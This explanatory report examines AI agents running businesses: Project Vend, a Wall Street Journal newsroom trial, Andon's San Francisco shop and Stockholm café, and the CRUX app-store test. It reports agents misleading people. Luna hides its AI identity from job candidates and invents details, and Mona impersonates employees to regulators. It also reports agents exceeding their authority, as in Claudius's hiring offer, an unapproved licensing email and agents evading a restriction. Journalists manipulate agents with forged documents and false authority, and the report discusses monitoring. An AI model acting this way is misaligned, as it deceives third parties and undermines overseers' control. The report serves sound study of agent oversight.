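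The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security staff. At some point it noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes then described a meeting with security that never took place, where it was told that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave this explanation to the baffled staff and went back to running the shop.

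Anthropic says it does not know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. It notes that parts of the set-up were deceptive, such as instructions telling Claudius it was using email when its messages went through Slack, and that Claudius had noticed some of the deception. Anthropic does not claim that this caused the episode.

Anthropic couldn't explain what happened, even though it had built the model and could read its notes. In the Village, by contrast, Sage could use the logs to trace o3's inventions to a plausible source, the placeholder that lost its label. Anthropic could have replayed the conversation from the records many times, with and without the deceptive parts, and counted how often Sarah appeared, but it reports no such test.

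### What Anthropic changed

By December 2025, when Anthropic published *Project Vend: Phase two*, the shop was mostly making money. The second phase has no exact starting date because Anthropic kept changing the set-up. The table lists the main changes and the effects Anthropic reports.

| Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later 4.5, replaced Sonnet 3.7 | No separate figure |
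| Software for keeping customer records | No separate figure |
| Stock list always shows what Claudius paid for each item | Meant to prevent sales at a loss; no separate figure |
| A web browser for checking prices and delivery times | Helped "a lot" alongside the required checks |
| Payment links, so that customers can pay before Claudius orders | Less risk of unpaid orders; no figure |
| Required checks before quoting a price or delivery time | Higher prices, longer waits, more realistic quotes |
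| A "CEO" agent supervising Claudius | Discounts down about 80%, free items halved, refunds tripled, store credits doubled |
| A separate agent for merchandise | A decent profit on many items, including some tungsten cubes |
| A second machine in San Francisco, and one each in New York and London | More places to sell; no separate profit figure |

Backlund also told Latent Space that a single agent had been jumping between ten or so Slack conversations at once, so Andon split it into parallel copies that each handled one conversation and shared some memory.

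Anthropic did not train a model for shopkeeping or add new defences against manipulation. Claudius still had no way to pay, so a human had to make each purchase.

As the second phase went on, weeks with a negative profit margin became rare across the four machines combined. The improvement seems to have come late, since Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) said that none of the company's vending agents, at Anthropic or elsewhere, had made a meaningful profit despite regular help from staff. It is also unclear what the profit figures leave out. Kapoor and colleagues list the project's cost as undisclosed, so outsiders cannot compare the shop's revenue with the staff hours and computing it required.

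### Why a checklist worked better than a boss

Anthropic named the CEO agent Seymour Cash and gave it a tool for setting targets, such as selling 100 items in a week. Claudius had to report to it in a Slack channel they shared. In one message Cash praised a day's revenue of $408.75, set a quarterly target of $15,000, forbade margins below 50 percent and closed with "Build the empire." It also said that $12,287.25 remained to be earned, but the correct amount based on the other figures in the message was $12,350.80.

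Discounts fell by about 80 percent after Cash arrived. But Claudius asked Cash for permission to be lenient, and Cash granted about eight times as many requests as it refused. It refused more than a hundred, so it must have granted more than 800. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both give up the full price of an item, while a discount gives up only part of it.

Without the underlying counts, these percentages can't show whether the shop became stricter. Suppose it had been giving 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10. Cutting the discounts by 80 percent saves $160, but tripling the refunds costs another $200, so the shop ends up worse off. If it had started with 5 refunds, tripling them would have cost only another $100, and the shop would have come out ahead. Anthropic suspects that the business may have started making money despite its CEO.

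When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to look up the price and delivery time before quoting either. Anthropic compares this requirement to rediscovering bureaucracy and counts it among the changes that helped most.

The two remedies gave the model different information. A lookup gives the model a supplier's price, which customers can't lower through flattery. Cash had little information beyond what Claudius told it, and it ran on the same underlying model, with the same tendency to please. Backlund said Cash usually began strictly, then agreed to an exception after Claudius explained that the customer was in a difficult situation. A checklist also specifies an agent's next step, while a target of zero sales at a loss specifies only the result.

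When left alone overnight, the two agents sometimes wrote to each other until morning about "eternal transcendence". Petersson guesses that after several hours the conversation consisted almost entirely of their own words, and both drifted back to being agreeable assistants. Anthropic largely stopped it with firmer prompts.

Clothius, the merchandise agent, had its own job and so had no such arguments with Claudius. Anthropic thinks this separation is part of why Clothius did better.

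### Who gets the credit for the profit

Nobody ran Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools in Anthropic's office, or Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones. Nearly everything changed between the earlier and later weeks, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the model, the tools and the procedures on profit.

Some of the claims are still better supported than others. The stock list plausibly helped because Claudius had lost most of its money selling cubes for less than it paid, and it could now see what it had paid. There is also a plausible reason the required checks helped, and the staff who watched them at work judged that they did. The case for the newer models rests only on the general expectation that a better model makes a better shopkeeper. Clothius's profit on tungsten cubes came partly from a laser etching machine that Andon bought, which brought the engraving in-house.

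Anthropic also reported that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. That alone would have reduced the number of discounts, so Seymour Cash may not account for all of the 80 percent drop.

With four machines, Anthropic could have run a better test. For instance, it could have put a CEO in charge of one San Francisco machine but not the other, and compared them after a month. Anthropic describes the project as a "free-form experiment". Such experiments are good for finding surprising results, but they make it hard to tell what caused them.

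### Onions, wages and a disputed election

The price checks did not prevent other kinds of mistakes. An engineer asked Claudius to agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Cash researched two wholesalers, found a range of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound, and proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65, with the two sides settling the difference in January. The price was sensible, but the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans this kind of contract. Another employee pointed this out, and Cash called off the deal.

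When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour. The offer was well below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

Anthropic had also let Claudius run a vote on what to call the CEO agent. One employee claimed without evidence that a whole section of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted the claim. According to Petersson, another persuaded Claudius that every Apple employee had voted for his suggestion, which added about 164,000 votes. Claudius then lost track of what the vote was about and announced that an employee named Mihir was the actual CEO.

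Andon reports a more serious trick from one of its deployments, without naming the office. Andon's software showed the agent only the display names of Slack users. Someone copied an Andon employee's profile and got the agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The flaw was in the scaffold, and a careful model might have fallen for the trick too. The laptops never shipped because a human still had to complete the purchase.

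In each of these cases, an overseer or a colleague who happened to be reading the channel stopped the agent in time. Kapoor and colleagues list the human role in Project Vend as "Monitoring", which covers the overseers but leaves out the people who restocked the shelves, bought the goods and talked Claudius out of bad decisions.

### Three weeks at *The Wall Street Journal*

Anthropic noticed that its staff were trying less often to break the shop. It wanted an adversarial setting it did not control, so it offered a machine to the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*. The trial began in mid-November 2025 and lasted three weeks. Joanna Stern, who hosted the machine, wrote about it in an article that To Vima also published. A longer reprint, *The Wall Street Journal Let AI Run An Office Vending Machine* (2025), includes the spending rules and some of the agents' private messages.

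The newsroom first got a version similar to phase one's, running on Sonnet 3.7 with a starting balance of $1,000. While only a handful of people could talk to it, Claudius refused to order a PlayStation "under any conditions" and would not sell cigarettes. Stern then opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists.

Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, took more than 140 messages to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in the basement of Moscow State University. It then announced a two-hour "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All" during which everything would be free. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then cited a made-up company rule and told it to stop charging altogether, and Claudius set every price to zero. Around this time it also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. It was soon more than $1,000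 in the red, although the paper returned the PlayStation.

Stern had to approve each purchase in this version, so she presumably approved the PlayStation. Human approval is a weak safeguard for the shop's money when the approver wants to see what happens next.

After a week, Anthropic and Andon switched the newsroom to the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. It could place orders of up to $80 without approval, which Anthropic had not allowed in its own offices. Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius rejected price cuts and special requests.

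Long came back with a PDF stating that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the paper's employees. She added minutes of a board meeting at which the directors had suspended Cash's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius rightly told Cash that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and that this looked like fraud, and Cash rightly told it to demand confirmation from the supposed board members. After the two agents discussed it further, Cash accepted the suspensions anyway, and everything was free again.

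This is the most informative moment in the trial because the agents had recognised the forgery but did not keep acting on that knowledge. Better forgery detection would therefore not have saved the shop. Anthropic and Andon suggested that the model may have found it harder to stay focused on its goals as messages and instructions accumulated. Nobody appears to have tested this, for example by showing the same documents to a newly started agent.

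### What the reporters found that employees had not

Unlike Anthropic's own phases, the *Journal*'s trial allows a comparison between similar shops with different customers. Sonnet 3.7 lost about $200 in a month serving Anthropic's staff, and went more than $1,000 into the red in about a week serving the *Journal*'s. The shops were not identical, but the customers were the biggest known difference between them.

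The *Journal*'s staff had no interest in the shop surviving. Anthropic's employees liked getting free things, but they worked for the company that made the model, and many of them presumably wanted the shop to stay open. None of them is known to have spent 140 messages on one argument. The newsroom results also cast doubt on the profits of phase two, because the improved version could make money when customers mostly wanted to buy things but gave away its stock when enough of them wanted it to fail.

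The reporters relied on false claims of authority, which had already worked in the vote for CEO and in the MacBook sale. This time the claims were made more patiently, with more convincing documents, and they ruined the business. As journalists, the reporters also published an account that Anthropic hadn't written. Stern called the trial "a complete disaster". Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, told her that he saw a list of things to fix, and that even this chaos was enormous progress over what earlier models would have managed.

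Two things limit how far the trial applies to other shops. The seventy journalists had been invited to outwit the AI and were looking for a story, so they tried to trick it far more often than ordinary customers would. Graham also said that the model had fewer guardrails than the versions Anthropic offers to the public, so a small business using the standard Claude might get a different result.

In a later newsroom test, before a conference in June 2026, Andon had an agent called Vendo buy supplies for attendees while about 25 *Fortune* journalists tried to make it fail. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Vendo rejected a letter an editor had forged on hotel stationery. It handled ordinary work less well, losing track of orders when dozens of requests came in at once and recording items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered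 everything the night before the conference. One rejected letter is weak evidence that models no longer accept forged documents, especially as Cash and Claudius also rejected theirs at first.

### The logs that stayed private

Full records of Project Vend exist. The agents work largely in Slack, which stores everything they post, and Andon exports their histories to text files for analysis. Neither Anthropic nor Andon appears to have published these files.

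Andon's safety report is the closest thing to them. It contains eight examples, some with long exchanges and the model's written reasoning. They come from seven machines at several AI and technology companies, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales between them. Andon has anonymised the examples, so a reader can't be sure which belong to Project Vend. One agent signs a letter as "Vendings and Stuff", the name Claudius chose for its business at Anthropic, but the same name appears in another example where the agent runs on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model.

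The report is more useful on how Andon monitors its agents. Staff read almost every conversation with customers. Separate AI models scan everything else as it happens and report obvious misbehaviour, but each sees only a short stretch of messages, so it often can't tell whether a claim is true. Andon occasionally gives another model longer stretches of the history to catch what they missed. It also gives the agents a place to write notes, tells them it is private, and reads the notes. Even so, Backlund said of the logs in 2026 that "we're also probably missing some things".

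This is more supervision than the Village had in 2025, and it stopped at least one unwanted email. A customer with an imaginary $1 million budget asked an agent to find new language-processing algorithms, and the agent drafted an email to MIT offering to license some. A human reviewer blocked the email. In October and November 2025, the Village's agents could still write to charities freely.

Outsiders can't check the published record the way Simon Willison checked the Village's after the email to Rob Pike. Even small disagreements between accounts stay unresolved, and important ones would be just as hard to settle. Anthropic writes that the overseers had to take control back from Mihir, the accidental CEO, while Petersson remembers Mihir resigning the day after. Anthropic writes that Claudius told customers to pay the invented Venmo account, while Lewis-Kraus writes that Claudius made payments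 to it. Petersson also remembers the first model as Sonnet 3.5, but Anthropic says it was 3.7.

The choice of examples is a bigger problem than their accuracy. Andon Labs says in *AI misbehaviour in the wild from Andon Labs safety report* that it intends to share "alarming incidents" periodically. Anthropic's posts favour episodes that are funny or that led to a fix. These are reasonable ways to choose stories, but they don't show how often such incidents happened. The public can't learn what share of customers got an unearned discount, or how many approvals it took to catch one bad order. For the newsroom trial, even the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, takes its dates from the *Journal*'s own article.

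General claims of success call for the most caution. Petersson, who sells AI-run businesses, told Lichtenberg that the Anthropic machine was doing so well after six months that it had become boring, and that a year on he doubted humans could do much better. But Anthropic wrote in December 2025, some nine months after the start, that its agents still needed "a great deal of human support". Backlund says newer models have improved the shop since then, and they may well have, but no one has published figures that would let anyone check.

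### Employees as stand-ins for outsiders

Without a list of risks to test, Anthropic's staff asked for metal cubes and onion contracts because it amused them, and so found behaviour that Andon's founders had not planned for. Outsiders are supposed to provide this kind of variety, but a developer can evidently get a good deal of it by letting a few hundred employees use an agent freely.

Participants in Project Vend could only test Claudius as customers. The outsiders who built and used Auto-GPT chose the scaffold, goals and accounts themselves, whereas Anthropic and Andon made those choices for Claudius. An employee could talk Claudius into a bad sale but couldn't give it a bank login or a new goal. The *Journal*'s reporters were outsiders to the company, but they too dealt with Claudius through a Slack channel and a touch screen that Andon had set up. The project therefore couldn't show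 what happens when strangers configure such an agent for their own purposes.

Keeping everything in-house had advantages. The people who saw a failure could change the scaffold themselves, as they did when they added purchase costs to the stock list. Mistakes mostly affected people who knew about the experiment and could laugh about it, such as the *Journal* employee whom Stern found searching the side of the machine for cash that Claudius claimed to have left there. Almost no third parties were involved until Andon opened a shop and a café to the public.

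## Andon Market and Andon Café: AI managers with employees and walk-in customers

After the vending machines, Andon Labs put an AI agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, in charge of a shop. Andon Market opened in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district in April 2026 and sells candles, books, prints, games and branded merchandise to walk-in customers. Another agent, Mona, began running a café in Stockholm that spring. Both agents have human staff who depend on them for shifts, and one employee has lost their job.

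Andon has described both businesses in blog posts but doesn't appear to have published full logs of either. Several reporters visited the shop, which let them check part of Andon's account.

### What Luna could decide

Andon's founders, Backlund and Petersson, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. They gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI store manager fired its first human* that Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It manages the shop through email, a phone line and security cameras.

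The founders kept more control than Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026) implied when it described them as free to sit back and observe. Andon obtained the permits and handles personnel matters, according to the Ukrainian site bzh.life's summary of a Bloomberg article. World Journal's *全美首家AI設計經營商店金山開業 只招2名人類員工協助* reports that Petersson told NBC Luna had full financial autonomy up to $100,000.

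| Matter | What Luna does | What Andon Labs does |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Hires painters; orders internet, waste collection and an alarm system | Signed the lease and obtained the permits |
| Money | Spends with the company card | Set the $100,000 limit |
| Stock, prices and hours | Decides | No approval step reported |
| Hiring | Advertises, interviews and chooses | Formally employs the workers |
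| Shifts | Draws up the rota | Arranges pay when Luna cancels a shift |
| Dismissal | Recommends | Reviews and carries out |

Andon guarantees its employees' pay and says they have full legal protection. When the shop opened, the company wrote, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," and followed this with "For now," as Fortune (2026) notes.

The workers earn $22 to $24 an hour without health insurance, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), which draws on *The New York Times*. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reported that women earned less. The gap is worth investigating, but a shop with two or three employees is too small to show whether the model tends to pay women less.

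### Job interviews with an AI

Luna advertised on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist and interviewed candidates by phone. It didn't always tell them that it was an AI. Backlund told Observer that when an Andon employee asked why, Luna answered that leading with this "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants".

One candidate apologised for not being able to see the interviewer's face because the camera was off. Luna then admitted that it was an AI and had no face. Felix Johnson, who became the store lead, had been wary of AI scams on Indeed and was astonished to learn after his interview that an AI had hired him.

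Luna reasoned that disclosure might drive away good applicants and put its own hiring needs first. The candidates, who were third parties, couldn't object to taking part in an experiment they didn't know about. Andon could have informed them without relying on Luna's judgement by opening every call with a recorded notice.

### Prices by telephone

Nothing in the shop has a price tag. Customers pick up a handset next to an iPad and ask Luna for the price. Luna compliments their choice and quotes a price, such as $28 for a mug, $14 for a handful of pistachios, or $10 for a bar of soap.

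In Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, a customer named Elliot Lee tries and fails to talk down the price of a $75 hoodie and find out the shop's profit margins. This looks like progress over Claudius, which had given discounts to almost anyone who asked, but Lee made only one attempt on one afternoon. The reporters who got the *Wall Street Journal*'s machine to fail needed far longer.

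During the same visit, Luna picked up from the conversation that a reporter was in the shop, and a note welcoming the news appeared on its touchscreen. Lee said, "Oh, sh-t — so it's listening to us." Walk-in customers had agreed to even less than the office workers who bought snacks from Claudius, and they may not have known that the agent could hear them when they weren't on the phone.

The cameras also affect the staff. Moneywise reports that Luna saw an employee using a smartphone during a slow period and then updated the employee handbook.

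### Candles, toilet-seat covers and tea

Luna kept ordering candles. It also bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet but put them on sale in the shop. Some of the branded clothing arrived with the logo misprinted as a plain circle instead of a smiling face.

Scheduling mistakes did more damage. Luna once scheduled nobody for three days, according to ABC7 News' *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*. Spider's Web says that rota errors closed the shop for several days. Luna also scheduled too few people for the weekend rush, and changed the rota after talking to the staff.

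The shop doesn't sell tea, but in a phone interview with NBC, Luna explained why it had chosen a particular brand of tea and how well that brand suited the shop. A few minutes later, Luna emailed NBC to correct the claim, writing, "I don't know why I said that." It added that it struggled with "fabricating plausible-sounding details under conversational pressure".

This correction is better than anything the AI Village's agents are known to have sent the charities they misled. But Luna's explanation that conversational pressure caused the error is also model output, and nobody has confirmed it. It's unclear how often Luna makes things up when talking to ordinary callers, who are less likely than a national broadcaster to get a correction.

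### Takings and losses

Luna forecast that the shop would make a profit within three months, though the founders said in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that this was unlikely. The shop didn't make a profit in that time and still hadn't made one in August.

Early in the experiment, the shop had lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* instead describes that figure as money Luna had spent. Luna calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. It later estimated monthly operating costs at $14,300 and monthly revenue at $6,000 to $8,000, which is roughly $200 to $270 a day, or about half the break-even amount.

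Those figures imply a monthly loss of $6,300 to $8,300. Luna supplied them to describe its own performance, and nobody outside Andon appears to have audited them. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a newsletter post that relies on *TIME* and on Andon's research, puts the remaining balance at $61,186 in mid-August. The shop had therefore used up nearly $39,000 in five months, or about $7,800 a month, which fits Luna's estimate. At this rate the money would run out next spring, about two years before the lease ends.

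The losses are poor evidence of how an AI manager would do in a shop that had to survive. Luna has instructions to make a profit, but the people around it have much less need for one. Johnson told Axios that the rent and operating costs were covered for three years. "We're not pushing sales," he said. (Axios names the backers as Anthropic "and its Andon Labs arm", although Andon is a separate start-up.)

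The revenue is also poor evidence of ordinary demand, because many visitors come to see the AI. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name 13 days after opening, concedes that curiosity brings people in only once and won't sustain a three-year lease.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon sent Mona the lease for the café, and the agent turned it into a list of urgent tasks, including registering the food business and paying a $13,000 deposit on time. Within days it advertised for staff. It hired two baristas, whom it manages over Slack.

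The café took in 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,659, in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Mona had made two unusual deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the total includes both payments, more than a quarter of it came from deals that may not be repeated.

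Mona's ordering was worse than Luna's. It missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. A barista came in on his day off for one that arrived at five in the morning. Mona also placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours. It bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. The staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, repeats Andon's account that Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame".

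When Mona applied for an alcohol licence, it wrote to the authorities as though it were an Andon employee. Observer reports that it expected officials to give a human priority over an AI. PYMNTS says that it impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators.

An official who gets such an email sees only the employee's name and will attribute the message to them. Andon can trace the message through its logs, but the employee may still have to answer for something they never wrote. The AI Village's email to Rob Pike at least disclosed that an AI had sent it.

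### Seventeen late shifts out of 23

In August 2026 Andon announced that Luna had decided to dismiss one of the shop's employees. As far as the company knew, no AI manager had fired a human before.

The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. Months earlier, Luna had written a rule that three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would trigger a formal written warning, and that further lateness could lead to dismissal, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). But the handbook containing the rule was no longer in Luna's memory, and Luna didn't apply it.

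Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, retells Andon's account of an employee's snack run on the company card. Luna approved the run and then withdrew its approval, but the employee went anyway. Another time, Luna saw that the employee was about to leave the shop unattended, but could only send a message telling them to "STOP".

Andon's staff eventually stepped in. Stan describes the steps:

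1. They asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules.
2. They asked it to assess whether the employee was still a good fit.
3. Luna recommended parting ways.
4. People at Andon reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) adds that Luna thought a person should break the news in a conversation. Luna then rushed to find a replacement. It recommended a candidate who had missed the first interview and may not have been qualified.

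### Whose decision it was

Andon admits that it had to remind Luna to act, but says the event changed its view of AI because it hadn't been sure a current model would make such a decision.

LobsterBlog gives a less flattering account, which it attributes to *TIME*. Luna first recommended a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after an Andon manager made clear that they wanted it. LobsterBlog is a weak source, but if its account is right and the employee hadn't yet had a written warning, Luna's own policy called for one and the manager pushed Luna to skip it.

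The accounts also disagree about earlier warnings. Stan writes that Luna had issued progressively stronger ones and arranged extra training. According to LobsterBlog, Andon's research found 27 late arrivals across the shop and the café, and the agents forgave every one without a warning. Both could be true if the warnings Stan describes were friendly Slack messages, which an employee could easily mistake for permission.

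A full transcript of the exchange between Luna and the Andon manager would settle the first disagreement. Even in Andon's version, asking whether someone is "still a good fit" after pointing out the rules they broke strongly suggests an answer. Andon could give fresh copies of Luna the same records many times, with and without that question, and count how often each group recommends dismissal. Until someone does this, the episode shows that a model will recommend firing someone when its operator raises the subject. It shows little about what Luna would have done on its own, except that it kept the employee on for months.

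The employee was protected because Andon was the legal employer. Someone other than Luna had to approve the dismissal, and any legal claim would be against the company. But the reviewer worked for Andon, which had prompted the decision. Neither Stan nor Barmann gives the employee's side or mentions an appeal or a chance to respond before the decision.

One colleague didn't seem troubled. He told Pirate Wires that the dismissed employee had been unreliable and strange to work with. He called his position "the easiest job I've ever had" and his manager "a damn near non-entity", and was more worried that the shop wasn't making money. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that other workers found the experience "nauseating and disgusting". Johnson had told ABC7 in the spring that working with Luna was "as good as it can be". Andon pays all of these people, so the critical remarks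 are probably more candid than the polite ones.

### Too kind, for now

Petersson argues that the AI manager was far from ruthless, since a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. Andon's wider findings, as LobsterBlog reports them, support him. Over four months, Luna and Mona approved every request for time off, including seven made less than 48 hours ahead that left the store closed. They paid above the market rate and agreed to pay more when asked.

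This leniency could also hurt the staff. Luna agreed to let an employee work every day in May to save for a car, which LobsterBlog says broke California labour law. The dismissed employee might have kept the job if Luna had enforced its policy after the third late arrival.

Another model might manage people quite differently. In Andon's test scenarios, where an employee's interests conflict with the business's, GLM 5.2 sided with the employee 63 percent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74 percent of the time. These results may not carry over to a real shop, and LobsterBlog doesn't report the number of scenarios or their wording. But the founders plan to replace Luna's model as better ones come out, so the staff could suddenly have a much stricter boss with the same name and Slack channel.

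Petersson says developers increasingly train models to be ruthless and to pursue goals, and he worries that people may not want to live with such models if the models can also fire them.

### Running it first

The founders say they have no plans for a chain of AI-run shops. They opened this one because they believe AI-run businesses are coming regardless and, as they put it, "we'd rather be the ones running it first while monitoring every interaction". They hope to learn how much autonomy an agent can responsibly have, and Petersson says society should decide what to do with the information.

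This is the argument for iterative deployment, applied to a case that involves employees, and it depends heavily on the promise to monitor every interaction. Andon does seem to record nearly everything. It could count late arrivals, find the missing handbook and quote Luna's messages from months before.

Andon Labs has a weaker record of acting on what it sees. In its August 2025 safety report, it listed inappropriate emails among the misbehaviour it looks for, but emails Mona sent under employees' names still reached Swedish officials the following spring. The lateness went on for months in a shop with cameras. Andon may have held back on purpose to see what Luna would do, which is reasonable in an experiment, but in that case the monitoring did more to protect the data than the people involved.

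The company is also ambivalent about human oversight. In its Y Combinator entry, *Andon Labs*, it calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage" and says it wants to build autonomous organisations without them. But at Andon Market, humans employ the workers, pay them for cancelled shifts and review dismissals. These arrangements protect the staff more than anything Luna is known to have done.

### Is the shop an advertisement?

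Barmann sees no clear purpose for the shop "beyond as a marketing tool for the startup behind it", and admits that his own article helps with that marketing. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) says more mildly that some might call it a stunt.

Andon's main customers are AI labs that want to know how well their models work autonomously, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*, so a famous AI-run shop is good for Andon's business. Andon Market's website displays its press coverage and calls the shop San Francisco's "first AI-owned boutique", with Luna as "Owner". But Andon signed the lease and employs the staff, so the word "owned" is publicity and misleads anyone who wants to know whom to complain to.

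Still, the company disclosed that it had to remind its AI manager to fire someone, which it probably would have left out if it were interested only in publicity. The disclosure isn't decisive, because a firm that sells tests of AI agents also benefits when agents fail in interesting ways. Backlund thinks a focus on failures hides how capable the agents are, and says of their capability, "that's what we want to show".

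The shop can be both an advertisement and an experiment, and the motive matters less than whether anyone can check the results. So far outsiders have confirmed what a visitor can see, such as the missing price tags and the many candles. They mostly have to trust Andon's own account of what Luna and its overseers wrote to each other.

### Andon opens its platform

In September 2026 Andon began offering others Pion, the software platform behind its businesses. Customers set a general direction, and an agent called Andonos divides the work among other agents, which have a terminal, email, a phone line, a browser and access to bank accounts. The Russian technology site ixbt.com reports that Pion is available as a preview to people on a waiting list and that Andon offers some teams grants to test it.

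Andon had been developing Pion internally for more than a year, and its vending machines, shop, café and radio stations already run on it. The company acknowledges that the agents make mistakes and these projects still lose money.

Pion's customers may step in at any level, but they don't have to deal with the other agents because Andonos passes on updates. This is a large change from the vending machines, where Andon's staff read almost every conversation. Customers can now rely on one agent's summary of what other agents did, and both Seymour Cash and the Village's memory files show how much can go wrong in such a summary.

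ixbt.com doesn't say what Pion records, who at Andon reads it, or whether customers have to publish anything. Some history must exist for Andonos to report on, but a private history is what any unsupervised agent leaves behind.

Responsibility also becomes harder to assign with Pion. At Andon Market, one company wrote the scaffold, set the goal, held the lease and employed the staff. With Pion, Andon supplies the scaffold and another company supplies the model. The customer is the operator, since they set the goal and can presumably switch the agents off. If a customer's agent hires someone and then recommends firing them, Andon won't necessarily be the employer who reviews the decision. ixbt.com mentions no rule requiring customers to offer the protections Andon gave its own staff.

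Pion also weakens the founders' claim that this future is coming regardless, because Andon is now helping to bring it about. Andon's customers haven't promised to monitor every interaction. The founders may well be right that somebody would have built such a platform.

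## CRUX: an agent publishes an iPhone app with every intervention recorded

When Luna recommended firing an employee, readers couldn't tell how much of the decision came from the agent and how much from the people at Andon who had raised the subject. Kapoor and colleagues designed an experiment that makes it easier to distinguish the agent's contribution from the humans'. They had an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, recorded each time a human stepped in and why, and released the full logs.

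The experiment is the first in CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a series of open-world evaluations by a team from universities, non-profits, companies and the UK AI Security Institute. The team includes Shoshannah Tekofsky of the AI Village, so its remarks about the Village aren't entirely independent.

### Why an app store

Researchers had plenty of evidence that agents can write code but knew much less about whether they can handle the paperwork of releasing it. To publish an iPhone app, a developer has to obtain signing certificates, prepare screenshots and a description, put a privacy policy on a public web page and fill out compliance questionnaires. Apple's reviewers then approve the app or send it back with objections. This process is hard to imitate in a sandbox because it usually takes several days and the developer has no control over the reviewers.

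The team also wanted to warn Apple early that if agents can publish an app almost entirely on their own, people can use them to flood the store with junk. The researchers asked for a simple app because they cared more about the forms than the programming.

### The set-up

The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that many people also use privately. It worked on a virtual Mac, isolated from the researchers' own machines, with administrator rights, control of the screen, and accounts at Gmail, GitHub and Apple's developer programme. The team kept most of OpenClaw's default settings, but added a helper agent to check the main agent's output and set the main agent to wake every five minutes instead of every thirty. Setup took about eight hours of work and $50 in model fees.

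The researchers mainly measured whether the app appeared in the store. They also measured how often the agent needed help, separating help that any agent would have needed from help that this agent should not have needed. They told the agent that they were testing it and would count avoidable requests against it, but that it could hand over tasks such as CAPTCHAs without penalty.

Two dry runs exposed bugs in the scaffold. The team stopped both before submission so that Apple's staff would not have to review test apps. During the real run, the team checked on the agent once a day, mainly in case it had stalled without reporting it.

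Apple requires a human to approve an app's release. Kapoor and colleagues write in the essay version of their paper that they met this requirement by prompting the agent to ask them before releasing the app, which it did. But the agent could operate the screen and had access to the developer account, so as far as the published description shows, this check depended on the agent's cooperation, as the Village's approval tool did.

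Such cooperation can fail. *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026) describes agents that got around an experimental restriction while doing their assigned tasks. An effect that had looked significant disappeared once the researchers enforced the restriction from outside the agents' reach.

### 45 minutes of work and ten days of waiting

The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later, and it went live in the store.

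The app works, though its sound switch does nothing and its App Store screenshot has visible formatting errors. Apple's reviewers objected to neither. The run therefore doesn't show how the agent would have handled a rejection, even though dealing with reviewers was part of the reason for choosing Apple.

The experiment cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had made a decision. Kapoor and colleagues think changes to the scaffold could have cut the total tenfold.

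### Five interventions

| What happened | What the team did | Whose limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Apple blocks simulated clicks on sensitive dialogs, such as two-factor login | Dealt with the dialog | Apple's rules |
| The developer account needed a login | Logged in | Apple's rules or the set-up |
| OpenClaw's background process crashed | Restarted it | The set-up |
| The app was ready for release | Approved it | Apple's rules |
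| The agent couldn't find credentials it already had | Suggested reusing them | The agent |

The table follows the essay version, because the paper groups the first four interventions under only three headings.

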